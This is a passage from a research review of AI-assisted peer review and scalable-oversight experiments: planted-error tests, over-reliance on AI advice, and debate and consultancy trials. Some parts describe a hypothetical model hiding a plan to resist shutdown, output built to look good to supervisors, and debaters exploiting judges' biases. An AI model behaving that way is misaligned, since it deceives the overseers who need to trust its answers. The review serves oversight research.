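About 26% of the AI criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised. Of these, 82% were correct, almost the same share as among the other AI criticisms, though a somewhat smaller share were highly significant. Some came from work that human reviewers rarely have time to do. For example, GPT-5.2 compared the equations in a physics paper with the authors' code and found that the description of the central method was ambiguous. The scientist who checked this criticism was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly read code when reviewing.

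AI reviewers also repeat each other more than human reviewers do. Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another and used a language model to find pairs that made the same point about the same part of the paper. After correcting for the model's errors, they found that 21% of pairs matched for two AI reviewers, compared with 3% for two humans.

An overlap of 21% is higher than it sounds, because even identical lists would score far below 100%. Two identical lists of four different criticisms would produce 16 pairs, of which only four would match (25%). Two identical lists of nine would produce 81 pairs and nine matches (11%). Shorter lists can therefore score higher, and the AI lists were shorter, which explains part of the gap. The figures still suggest that two AI reviewers make many of the same points, so a junior should not treat the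 same objection from three models as three independent opinions.

Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel makes more sense than replacing the panel with several AI reviewers. A single AI reviewer raised 27% of the points a given human reviewer made, about the same as a second human (26%). Three AI reviewers together covered only 46% of human criticisms, although they commented on the same parts of the paper in 83% of cases.

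### Whether juniors benefit more

No published study has measured whether AI critiques help junior reviewers more than senior ones. The closest evidence is a survey of 51 people who had received the ICLR feedback, reported in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Respondents with more reviewing experience were less likely to revise their reviews (a correlation of −0.30), while career stage made no clear difference.

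This is weak evidence. The respondents were volunteers, and 57% of them had revised a review, about twice the rate in the full trial. The team also tested several characteristics, so one could have appeared to matter by chance. Even if the result is real, it does not show that the less experienced reviewers benefited. They may have had more to improve or been more willing to do what the AI suggested.

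*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on giving authors AI feedback on their papers. Early-career authors who received it posted 18.9% more revisions, but the effect was not statistically significant among more experienced authors. The experiment counted revisions, which do not always improve a paper. Authors also know their work well enough to dismiss a bad suggestion, but a junior reviewer who is new to the topic may not.

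Kim, Deng and colleagues surveyed ICML reviewers who had used language models in their work. In the survey, 76% said that their reviews had improved and 57% that they had become more confident, and these answers were broadly similar across career stages. Reviewers who had won the conference's top award were more likely to say that they checked the AI's output extremely carefully. Careful checking may matter more than rank, but the survey relied on reviewers' descriptions of their own behaviour.

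A direct test would have juniors and seniors judge similar papers with and without AI critiques, then calculate

extra benefit to juniors = (junior score with AI − junior score without) − (senior score with AI − senior score without).

The score should measure accuracy, for example by the share of criticisms that independent experts consider correct and important. The NeurIPS 2026 experiment, which randomly varies the AI help that reviewers receive, could provide some of this evidence if the organisers compare the results for reviewers with different levels of experience.

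### Rejecting the wrong criticisms

Until someone runs that test, the AI mistakes found in the *Nature*-family study are the best guide to what a junior reviewer would have to catch. The scientists wrote 260 comments about weaknesses in the AI reviews. Their most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the AI lacked knowledge of what researchers in the field consider normal. In another 46, they criticized demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope, and in 37 they pointed out that something the AI had called missing was in the paper.

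A careful junior can catch many mistakes of the last kind. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models. But the paper described the correction over several lines and included an equation. Someone with no knowledge of climate science could have found it by searching for "calibration" or "observed".

Knowledge of the field is harder to replace. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper from CERN, the European physics laboratory, for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The details were missing, but the scientist who rated the criticism called it irrelevant because CERN keeps this information internally and does not normally expect authors to release it. A junior from another field could confirm that the details were missing and wrongly accept this as a serious fault.

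Juniors can also do harm by rejecting correct criticisms. Suppose an AI system makes 100 criticisms, of which 86 are correct, close to GPT-5.2's rate. A junior who rejects half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the correct ones keeps about 77 correct and 7 wrong. The share that is correct rises to 92%, matching the best human reviewers, but the junior discards nine correct criticisms to remove seven wrong ones. A junior who rejects criticisms at random loses correct ones without improving that share.

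Even experts often disagree about which criticisms to reject. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.28. Kim, Yoon and colleagues prefer another measure of agreement, which gives 0.82, because kappa can be low when nearly all the answers fall into one category. But the rare category, rejected criticisms, is what matters for this task. If both scientists rejected about the same share of criticisms, the published figures imply that each rejected about 11%, and that when one rejected a criticism, the other also did only a little more than a third of the time.

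Someone who accepted every criticism without reading it would therefore have agreed with a scientist about 89% of the time, so overall agreement is a poor test of whether a junior can do this job. The organiser should take criticisms that several experts agree are correct or wrong, and measure separately how many of the wrong ones the junior rejects and how many of the correct ones the junior keeps.

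A second AI system cannot yet safely replace the junior rater. Kim, Yoon and colleagues built an automatic judge to apply the same three steps. On nearly the same set of papers, it gave full passes to 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, while the scientists had passed 60.0%.

A panel can instead divide the checking between juniors and seniors. Juniors would write down their own view of the paper before seeing the AI's criticisms, so that the criticisms do not shape it. They would then mark each criticism as confirmed by the paper, contradicted by the paper or dependent on knowledge of the field, and copy out the passage they relied on. A senior would read only the criticisms that depend on field knowledge, plus a sample of the others to check the juniors' work. Juniors may not realise that a criticism depends on field knowledge, so the organiser should give them examples like the one from CERN.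 Even with this help, some may accept wrong AI advice.

In alignment research, even a senior's answer may not settle an objection. For example, an AI reviewer might object that a paper's results may not apply to deception that arises by accident, because its authors deliberately trained the model to deceive. A junior could confirm that the authors trained the model this way. A senior might dismiss the objection because researchers in the field often use such models, but common practice does not show that the results carry over. The CERN scientist could appeal to an established convention, while alignment researchers still disagree about many of theirs. For objections like this, the panel should ask seniors with different views and record their reasons as well as whether they accept the criticism.

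## Testing reviewers with planted errors

When experts disagree about whether a criticism is right, an organiser cannot easily mark a junior's answer. Planted errors avoid this problem, because the experimenter starts with papers that seem sound and keeps a list of every change. Reviewers read the altered papers as they normally would, and someone who doesn't know who wrote each report counts the changes it mentions. The result is

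detection rate = errors found / errors planted.

The errors should vary in type and severity, because a reviewer who catches a gross mistake may miss a slight one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used three levels of severity. A subtle numerical error might make the abstract differ from the results in the second decimal place, a clear one might swap two digits, and a blatant one might make a set of percentages add up to more than 100.

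### Human reviewers

Medical reviewers find about a third of planted errors or fewer. In an experiment published in 1998, researchers at the *BMJ* inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded found a median of two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

The *BMJ* later ran a larger trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004). The team took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and put nine major and five minor errors into each. Just over 600 reviewers agreed to take part, about half of those the team considered. A later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reports that reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper,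 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

Reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers, but many still missed it. This fault in how the trial assigned patients to treatments undermines the whole comparison between them. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with less than 40% of those who did not reject it.

These counts may understate how many errors the reviewers could find. Schroter and colleagues suggest that some stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper. Others searched for the article online, found that a journal had already published it, and assumed it must be good. But some of those who found the original guessed that someone had altered their copy and looked harder. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had also found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 compared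 with 2.67), so the later averages come from a better-than-average group.

Counting errors is a more consistent way to score a report than rating its quality. Two people who counted the major errors in the same reports agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Two editors who rated the quality of the same reports agreed less, with an intraclass correlation of 0.65. Error counts and quality ratings were still correlated, at 0.53, among 124 reviewers of a fictitious medical manuscript.

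Schroter and colleagues made sure their groups were similar in age, research activity and statistical training, but they do not report whether any of these predicted how many errors a reviewer found, so the trial cannot show whether seniors find more errors than juniors. It does show that matching established reviewers would be a low standard, since a junior who found four of the nine errors would have beaten the average on every paper.

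### Training reviewers to find errors

At the start of the *BMJ* trial, the team randomly assigned reviewers to a full-day workshop, a self-taught package based on the same materials, or no training. Reviewers received the first paper before the training, the second two to three months after it, and the third about six months later.

| Group | Major errors found, second paper | Major errors found, third paper | Recommended rejecting the second paper |
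|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |

Trained reviewers found up to one more of the nine errors in the second paper than untrained reviewers did. In the third paper, they found 0.5 to 0.7 more, and the difference was not statistically significant after the team adjusted for scores on the first paper and for multiple comparisons. The gap narrowed mainly because the untrained group improved. They may have learned from practice, or the third paper's errors may have been easier to find.

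Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, is slightly more positive about training. Its review *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers 2.7, a difference of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90). These appear to be the *BMJ* team's unadjusted results for the third paper. Cochrane rates this evidence low-certainty. Most of the training studies it reviewed left out important information and included too few reviewers, and it is unclear whether they measured review quality reliably.

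Other kinds of training have not clearly improved editors' ratings of reviews. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* offered a four-hour workshop, studied in *Effect of attendance at a training session on peer reviewer quality* (1998), and sent reviewers editors' comments in the two trials described in *Effect of written feedback by editors on quality of reviews*. According to Schroter and colleagues, neither improved the reviews. The journal also randomly paired some new reviewers with senior mentors, who discussed each of the new reviewers' first three reviews with them. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials of training, feedback and mentoring, involving 616 reviewers, and found no overall effect on quality, although results varied considerably between trials.

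Most of this evidence is about editors' ratings, so mentoring could still help juniors find errors. Self-study did at least as well as the workshop and costs less, so an organiser who wants to offer short training should probably choose it and schedule it just before the work begins. One day of training is unlikely to turn a weak reviewer into a good one, so the organiser still needs to select juniors carefully.

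### AI systems

AI systems have improved quickly on this kind of test. For *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short computer science papers with one error each. GPT-4, given nine attempts at each paper, found seven of the errors, and eight other models found none. The six papers where GPT-4 failed left out the full proof, so it could not find the error by following the reasoning and would have needed to know from elsewhere that the claim was false.

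The best systems tested in 2026 found about 70% to 80% of the errors planted in real papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. Their best system, OpenAIReview using GPT-5.5, found 71.6%. OpenAIReview reads a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers, and the best systems found 70.6% in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning.

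These rates are more than twice those of the *BMJ* reviewers, but the papers and errors were different, and the AI systems wrote much more. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 51 per paper. A human reviewer who listed that many possible problems would probably also find more of the planted errors.

Results also depend heavily on the model and its instructions. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. For Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, replacing that request with detailed reviewing instructions raised the detection rate from 28.8% to 61.0% in astrophysics and from 34.4% to 73.3% in machine learning. The agent only read the paper and replied when given the short request, but it wrote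 and ran code to check calculations in the astrophysics papers when given the detailed instructions.

Weaker models miss most errors even with better instructions. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Each error contradicted something elsewhere in the paper or in a figure, so a careful reader could find it. Two older open-weight models found 12.1% of the errors with ordinary instructions and 22.2% when told to check claims against the results, tables and figures. They found fewer errors when they were shown the figures. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway, so a junior rater should look at a graph before accepting an AI's criticism of it.

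### Omissions and combined reviews

Litvak's first set of errors was too easy for the leading models, so he made the test harder by deleting information as well as changing it. Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions. In one paper, none of the systems pointed out that statements about preregistration (publishing a research plan before collecting data) and about reporting every measure taken were missing. Without these statements, a reader cannot tell whether the researchers tried several analyses and reported only the one that worked.

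Juniors with a checklist may be good at finding omissions, since they don't have to think of the missing item themselves. In the study by Chauvin and colleagues, novices with a checklist found most of the incomplete reporting in medical trials. A panel could have an AI system look for contradictions and calculation errors while juniors check for missing information, but none of these studies tested this combination.

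Errors that depend on several passages are sometimes easier to find than errors within one. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found 85.2% of the flaws that Nguyen and colleagues planted in experimental design and analysis, but only 47.3% of small changes to equations and numbers. Zubeldia and colleagues tested several systems on astrophysics papers, including their own, Skepthical, which must retrieve each cited paper and compare it with the claim. Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage on machine learning papers, probably because the models already knew more of that literature.

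Combining different models finds more errors than relying on one. Nguyen and colleagues raised the detection rate from 71.6% to 83.3% by combining the results of six models in the same reviewing system. Running the same model again helps less. When Litvak ran each of the general-purpose models three times, the repeats found no additional errors.

However, the combined list can be far too long to use. The 11 systems in Litvak's main comparison made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many were presumably duplicates, but a junior would still have to sort through all the comments to find the real errors.

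### False alarms

A reviewer who objects to every sentence would find every planted error, so a detection rate means little without a count of false alarms. Most of these studies did not measure them:

| Study | Errors planted | Share found | Did it measure false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues (human reviewers) | 9 major and 5 minor in each of 3 papers | 29% to 33% of major errors | No |
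| Liu and Shah | 13 in 13 short papers | 54% | Noted them in 2 papers |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Four types, in papers from 8 fields | 71.6% (best system) | No, only users' complaints |
| Alharbi | 145 in 55 papers | 12.1% to 22.2% | No |
| Litvak | 100 in 10 papers | 71% (best system) | No |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357 in 30 papers | 70.6% and 81.1% (best in each field) | Yes |

Zubeldia and colleagues also gave each system an unaltered copy of every paper and checked the problems it reported there. They ran code to check objections to numbers, used algebra software for mathematics, and had panels of AI models judge the rest. Excluding two small open-weight models, all nine systems had false-alarm rates below 9% in astrophysics. In machine learning, six of the nine had rates below 10%, and the highest was 22.7%. Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. Among the leading systems,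 30% of those objections were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

The true rates may be higher because the team counted only clearly false objections and put doubtful ones in a separate category. When scientists checked AI criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, they judged 14% to 18% incorrect. Zubeldia and colleagues also used Skepthical's mathematics module to check mathematical objections, including Skepthical's own, which could have favoured their system.

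The false-alarm rate can also be misleading when the number of objections changes. On the machine learning papers, detailed instructions reduced GPT-5.5's false alarms from 12 to 9, but its total objections fell from 131 to 69. The false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 13%, even though a senior would have had fewer false alarms to deal with. An organiser should record false alarms per paper as well as the rate.

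Downvotes give some idea of which comments waste time. Nguyen and colleagues let the public use OpenAIReview and examined 283 comments that users had downvoted. An AI judge classified 109 as false alarms and 49 as trivial. But users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so these figures cannot measure how often the system is wrong.

### A test for a junior panel

An organiser can test juniors in the same way before relying on their ratings. The papers should be unpublished, so that nobody can look up the original, and already checked by seniors. Planting four errors per paper, as Zubeldia and colleagues did, leaves the paper looking fairly normal. A second person should confirm that each change is an error and that a reader could detect it, because even a perfect reviewer will score well below 100% if many planted errors are invalid. When Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their AI-generated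 errors, they found 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors at all.

Each junior should receive a mix of altered and unaltered papers. For each paper, a random half of the juniors should get the altered copy, so that the organiser can compare reports on the two versions. If a junior flags something in an unaltered copy, a senior needs to check it before counting it as a false alarm, since the original paper may contain real errors.

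Suppose a junior finds 14 of 20 planted errors. The observed rate is 70%, but with so few errors, luck has a large effect. A standard method for estimating the range, the Wilson interval, uses the formula

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of errors planted, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. This junior could be little better than someone who finds half the errors, or could be excellent. Another junior who found only ten of 20 would have an interval from 30% to 70%, which overlaps with the first, so the organiser should not choose between them on this result alone.

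To compare two raters with true detection rates p₁ and p₂, the number of errors each should look for is roughly

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold:

| True detection rates | Errors needed per rater |
|---|---|
| 70% and 40% | About 40 |
| 70% and 50% | About 90 |
| 70% and 60% | About 350 |

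Comparing two individuals usefully therefore takes around 90 errors each, unless the gap between them is very large. Somewhat fewer may be enough if both read the same papers. At four errors per paper, 90 errors would take 23 papers. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent nearly two hours on each paper, so the test would take each junior more than 40 hours. Planting ten errors per paper would reduce the number of papers to nine, but reviewers may stop looking once they have found enough errors to reject the paper.

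Comparing groups is usually more practical. But if ten juniors each look for 20 errors, an organiser cannot treat the outcome as 200 independent results, because careful people tend to find more errors than careless ones. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors in the first *BMJ* paper, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each error, luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 1.4. The reviewers evidently differed in skill or effort, which is a good reason to test people before choosing them.

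That spread can be used to estimate how many reviewers a comparison between juniors and seniors would need:

people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation)² / (difference to detect)².

The organiser would need about 57 juniors and 57 seniors to detect an average difference of one error in nine, but only 15 in each group to detect a difference of two. An alignment panel is unlikely to have 57 seniors, so its test could detect a large gap between the groups but would probably be too small to show that they are equally good.

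The organiser also has to weigh the extra errors a reviewer finds against the time spent checking false alarms. For example, suppose one junior finds 14 of 20 errors and raises five false alarms, while another finds 17 and raises 40. If a senior spends ten minutes on each objection, checking the second junior's 57 objections takes over six hours longer than checking the first junior's 19. Finding three more errors may be worth that time if missing one could lead a lab to rely on a faulty safety test, but probably not if the errors are minor.

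### Flaws that are hard to plant

An experimenter can plant only errors they already understand, and most planted errors are small enough to insert by changing or deleting a passage. Some of the most serious problems in research are not like this. Suppose researchers ask an AI model 1,000 times whether it would resist being switched off. It always answers no, so they conclude that it would not resist. The numbers are correct, but a model that planned to resist and to hide its plan could give the same answers, so the experiment is uninformative.

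To plant this flaw in a sound paper, the experimenter would have to replace its whole experiment and invent new results. Seniors might then disagree about how serious the flaw was, leaving the test without a clear answer key. It is even harder to edit a good paper into one that asks the wrong question. Zubeldia and colleagues left out novelty, significance and missing controls because these have no clear right answer. Doing well on planted errors therefore shows that a junior can find mistakes in a paper, but not that they can judge whether its experiment was worth doing.

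The mix of errors also affects the score, and Litvak points out that nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. Suppose a rater finds 90% of incorrect numbers and 20% of omissions. The rater's overall score is 76% if 80% of the planted errors are incorrect numbers and the rest are omissions, but 34% if those proportions are reversed. An organiser should report the results separately for each type and give most weight to the types that would change a paper's conclusion.

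An AI system may find errors inserted by another AI system unusually easy to notice. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate their detection rates. For a panel that uses AI critiques, senior experts should therefore write at least some of the errors.

Early drafts of real papers could provide more realistic flaws. A research group may have a draft that a colleague criticised because its main experiment could not support the conclusion, and a later version that fixed the problem. The organiser could give juniors the first draft and see whether they notice the same flaw. This would test their judgment of the whole experiment, and nobody would have to invent a mistake. But it covers only flaws that somebody has already recognised, so it cannot test whether a junior would question a false assumption that the seniors share.

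## What assisted-judge experiments show about judging open-ended research

Experiments with assisted judges are the best evidence on whether AI help could bring junior raters close to senior experts, since we have no direct test of AI critiques on junior raters. In these experiments, people make decisions with the help of AI critiques, debates or evidence, mostly on short questions with known answers.

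### Sandwiching and the expert gap

Ajeya Cotra proposed the basic design in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). She called it sandwiching because the AI model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts cannot do the task alone, and the model has much of the knowledge they lack but is unreliable. The non-experts work with the model without help from the experts, who check only the final result. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model that has memorised both good research and debunked claims.

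The experts' check is essential. A commenter on the proposal warned that a method judged only by its users would probably produce "something designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good".

The result of such an experiment can be expressed as

share of the expert gap closed = (assisted − unassisted) / (expert − unassisted).

If non-experts score 52% alone and 66% with AI help, and experts score 77%, the help closes 14 points of the 25-point gap, or 56%.

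Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) were the first to test the design, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered two sets of multiple-choice questions while chatting freely with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. One set, MMLU, contains specialised exam questions. The other, QuALITY, contains questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants could consult for only five minutes.

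| Questions | People alone | AI alone (best method) | People with AI | Experts | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% | 90.0% | 55% |
| QuALITY | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 93.5% | 63% |

The formula doesn't account for how well the AI does alone. Someone who copied the best AI answers would have closed 26% of the gap on MMLU and 41% on QuALITY. People with AI did clearly better than that, so they contributed something beyond the AI's answers.

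The experiment was small. Bowman and colleagues counted four people for each set of questions, after excluding a fifth from each group who did very well without help. They also told participants the right answer after every question, which nobody could do for a panel judging new research. The expert scores are published estimates, and the one for MMLU is a guess at what a committee of experts would achieve.

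In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the MMLU conversations and found that people were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the AI. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but they suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the AI's. This strategy works for exam questions because people often know whether they remember a fact, but a junior rater may not know which of an AI's criticisms they are competent to judge.

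### Critiques and debates from 2022 to 2024

Early studies tested two main kinds of help. In one, an AI system criticises a piece of work and a person decides whether the criticism is right. In the other, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In the original version, the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

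Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. McAleese and colleagues (2024) found a similar benefit from critiques of model-written code. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that AI critics in this line of work also invented problems. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-AI Complementarity* that McAleese's critic outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

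Michael and colleagues (2023) tested debate on QuALITY questions. Their human judges could not read the story, but the debaters could quote from it. The judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters on similar questions, with both people and weaker AI models as judges. Debate helped, and judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often even when they were defending the wrong answer.

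Experiments that hide the story from the judge favour debate. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so part of the benefit comes from debaters finding evidence. A junior rater can read the whole paper, so debate would probably help less in evaluating research than in the hidden-story experiments. An AI system could still help by pointing to a passage in a long appendix that the junior would otherwise have skipped.

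### Over-reliance on AI advice

Over-reliance means accepting AI advice even where it is wrong. For questions with two possible answers, its cost is easy to calculate. If the AI is right on a share a of the questions,

assisted accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × c,

where k is the share of the AI's right answers that the person keeps, and c is the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects. Someone who accepts everything is exactly as accurate as the AI. To beat it, a person who rejects some right answers needs

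c / (1 − k) > a / (1 − a).

As an AI becomes more accurate, people find it harder to improve on its answers. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a person who rejects 10% of its right answers must correct more than 30% of its wrong ones to be more accurate than the AI alone. If the AI is right 90% of the time, that person must correct more than 90% of its wrong answers.

Recchia and colleagues tested the 75% case in two studies. In the first, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person got four questions, and the AI's initial answer was right on three. After talking to the AI, participants were right 71% of the time, up from about 55%, but they would have scored 75% by copying its initial answers. Half of them had also read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. These arguments made people more accurate when the AI was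 wrong, but did not improve accuracy overall.

The second study gave people more time and better sources. Each of its 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes per question checking the AI's answer online. Half also received an AI-written list of points to investigate. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without the list, so the list did not improve accuracy, even though experts had confirmed that it contained at least one useful lead where the AI was wrong. Participants in both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even the wrong ones.

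Jain and colleagues found a more effective kind of help for people judging whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and individual people were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people were more accurate.

The team then showed separate groups different parts of the AI's output for these difficult sentences. People who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help. This material raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5%). People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better where the verdict was right, at about 85%, but significantly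 worse than unaided people where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

An organiser should therefore show juniors the passages an AI system has found before its conclusion, if they see the conclusion at all. But this advice may apply only to beginners. In a later round, when raters had more practice, their unaided accuracy on all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them with the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

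Results were weaker on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested members of the public on nine sets of questions, including graduate-level science and the detection of deception. On 122 questions where the AI's confidence was low, people's accuracy rose from 28% to 38% when they saw its two most likely answers with explanations, which only matched the AI alone. Their accuracy rose 17 points on questions the AI got right, but the 5-point rise on those it got wrong could have been due to chance.

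Experts can rely too much on AI as well. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. This is a more open-ended task than answering factual questions. The experts disagreed with only 44% of the wrong ratings, and with 10% of the correct ones. Many who recognised a problem in the AI's rating still left their own rating unchanged.

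### Debate trials in 2026

The largest recent trial found that debate can correct people's false beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

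Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. Among those who questioned a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Debate seems to work better, but its readers were still wrong about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the weaker models in the trial, scored about 85% on these topics before reading any debate. The comparison is not quite fair because the human sample deliberately included people with false beliefs. Even so, most participants would have been more accurate if they had copied Sonnet 4's answers.

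The comparison with consultancy also gives debate an advantage, because Carro and colleagues made the adviser argue for the wrong answer in half its sessions. An organiser would normally ask an AI system for its honest opinion, which researchers call open consultancy. Recchia's participants failed to beat this version.

Combining several people's answers helped more than having them talk. When Carro and colleagues weighted people's votes by their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate condition, small groups discussed the debate for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after). This is another reason to collect juniors' ratings separately.

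Weighting judgments by confidence is riskier than Carro's trial suggests. In that trial, people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. But in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the most confident judges were right less than half the time. In that study, judges who reported more debating experience were no more accurate, and those who knew about the bias a debater was exploiting were just as likely to fall for it.

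Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps an AI judge, using programming and logic problems whose answers a computer can check. One model proposed a solution, another (the critic) agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model (the judge) decided whether it was right. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and judges checked less for themselves after reading its opinion.

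A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. If the same holds for people, a panel can give juniors one critique per paper and spend the remaining time making sure they check that critique.

### Conditions for transfer to research evaluation

Most of these experiments share five features. The question has a known answer and is short, experts agree on the answer, and someone can quote evidence for it. The assistant is also usually more accurate than the unaided judge. Research evaluation has some of these features, depending on what the rater is judging:

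| What the rater judges | Known answer? | Short question? | Do experts agree? | Quotable evidence? | Is AI more accurate than a junior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, calculations and code | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Probably |
| Complete reporting | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Only for what is present | Unclear |
| Whether the evidence supports the claim | Sometimes, later | If someone narrows it | Partly | Partly | Unknown |
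| Novelty | Only if an earlier paper has the same result | Sometimes | Partly | Yes, from the earlier paper | Probably, at searching |
| Importance for future AI systems | Rarely | No | Weakly | Rarely | Unknown |

These entries are rough judgments, since nobody has tested juniors and AI systems side by side on every row. They suggest that the experiments are good evidence of how well assisted raters can check numbers, but poor evidence of how well they can judge importance.

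Wang and colleagues sort their ten review criteria by whether a reliable answer exists when the reviewer has to decide. They consider the answer relatively reliable only for completeness of reporting. They think reviewers have some of the evidence they need to judge technical correctness, sound methods and reproducibility, but that no reliable answer exists yet for novelty and importance.

Researchers can give an open-ended task a known answer by starting from a finished product. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) wrote out the requirements of real websites and tested whether non-experts could guide an AI system to a similar specification. Asking users a series of narrow multiple-choice questions raised the share of requirements met from 36% to 55% with one model. However, most of the users were simulated. The target also described something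 that already existed, and nobody can write such a target for the best way to study deception in future AI systems.

Jain and colleagues had people judge single sentences partly because reliable answers were easier to get for sentences than for whole responses. An organiser can similarly narrow a question about a paper, but the narrower question may no longer serve its purpose. Xu and colleagues had an AI system split questions into smaller ones, which improved accuracy by 25 points on story questions but did not improve it on deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the system produced questions about the gardening advice and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

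The gap-closed formula requires an expert score, which means little if experts disagree. Experts can agree fairly well when the criteria are narrow. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three specialists used a shared rubric to judge the feasibility, credibility and consistency of 280 AI-assisted social science projects, and their average kappa was 0.67. In TASTE, where raters judged the overall promise of alignment proposals, agreement was close to chance except when raters were very confident.

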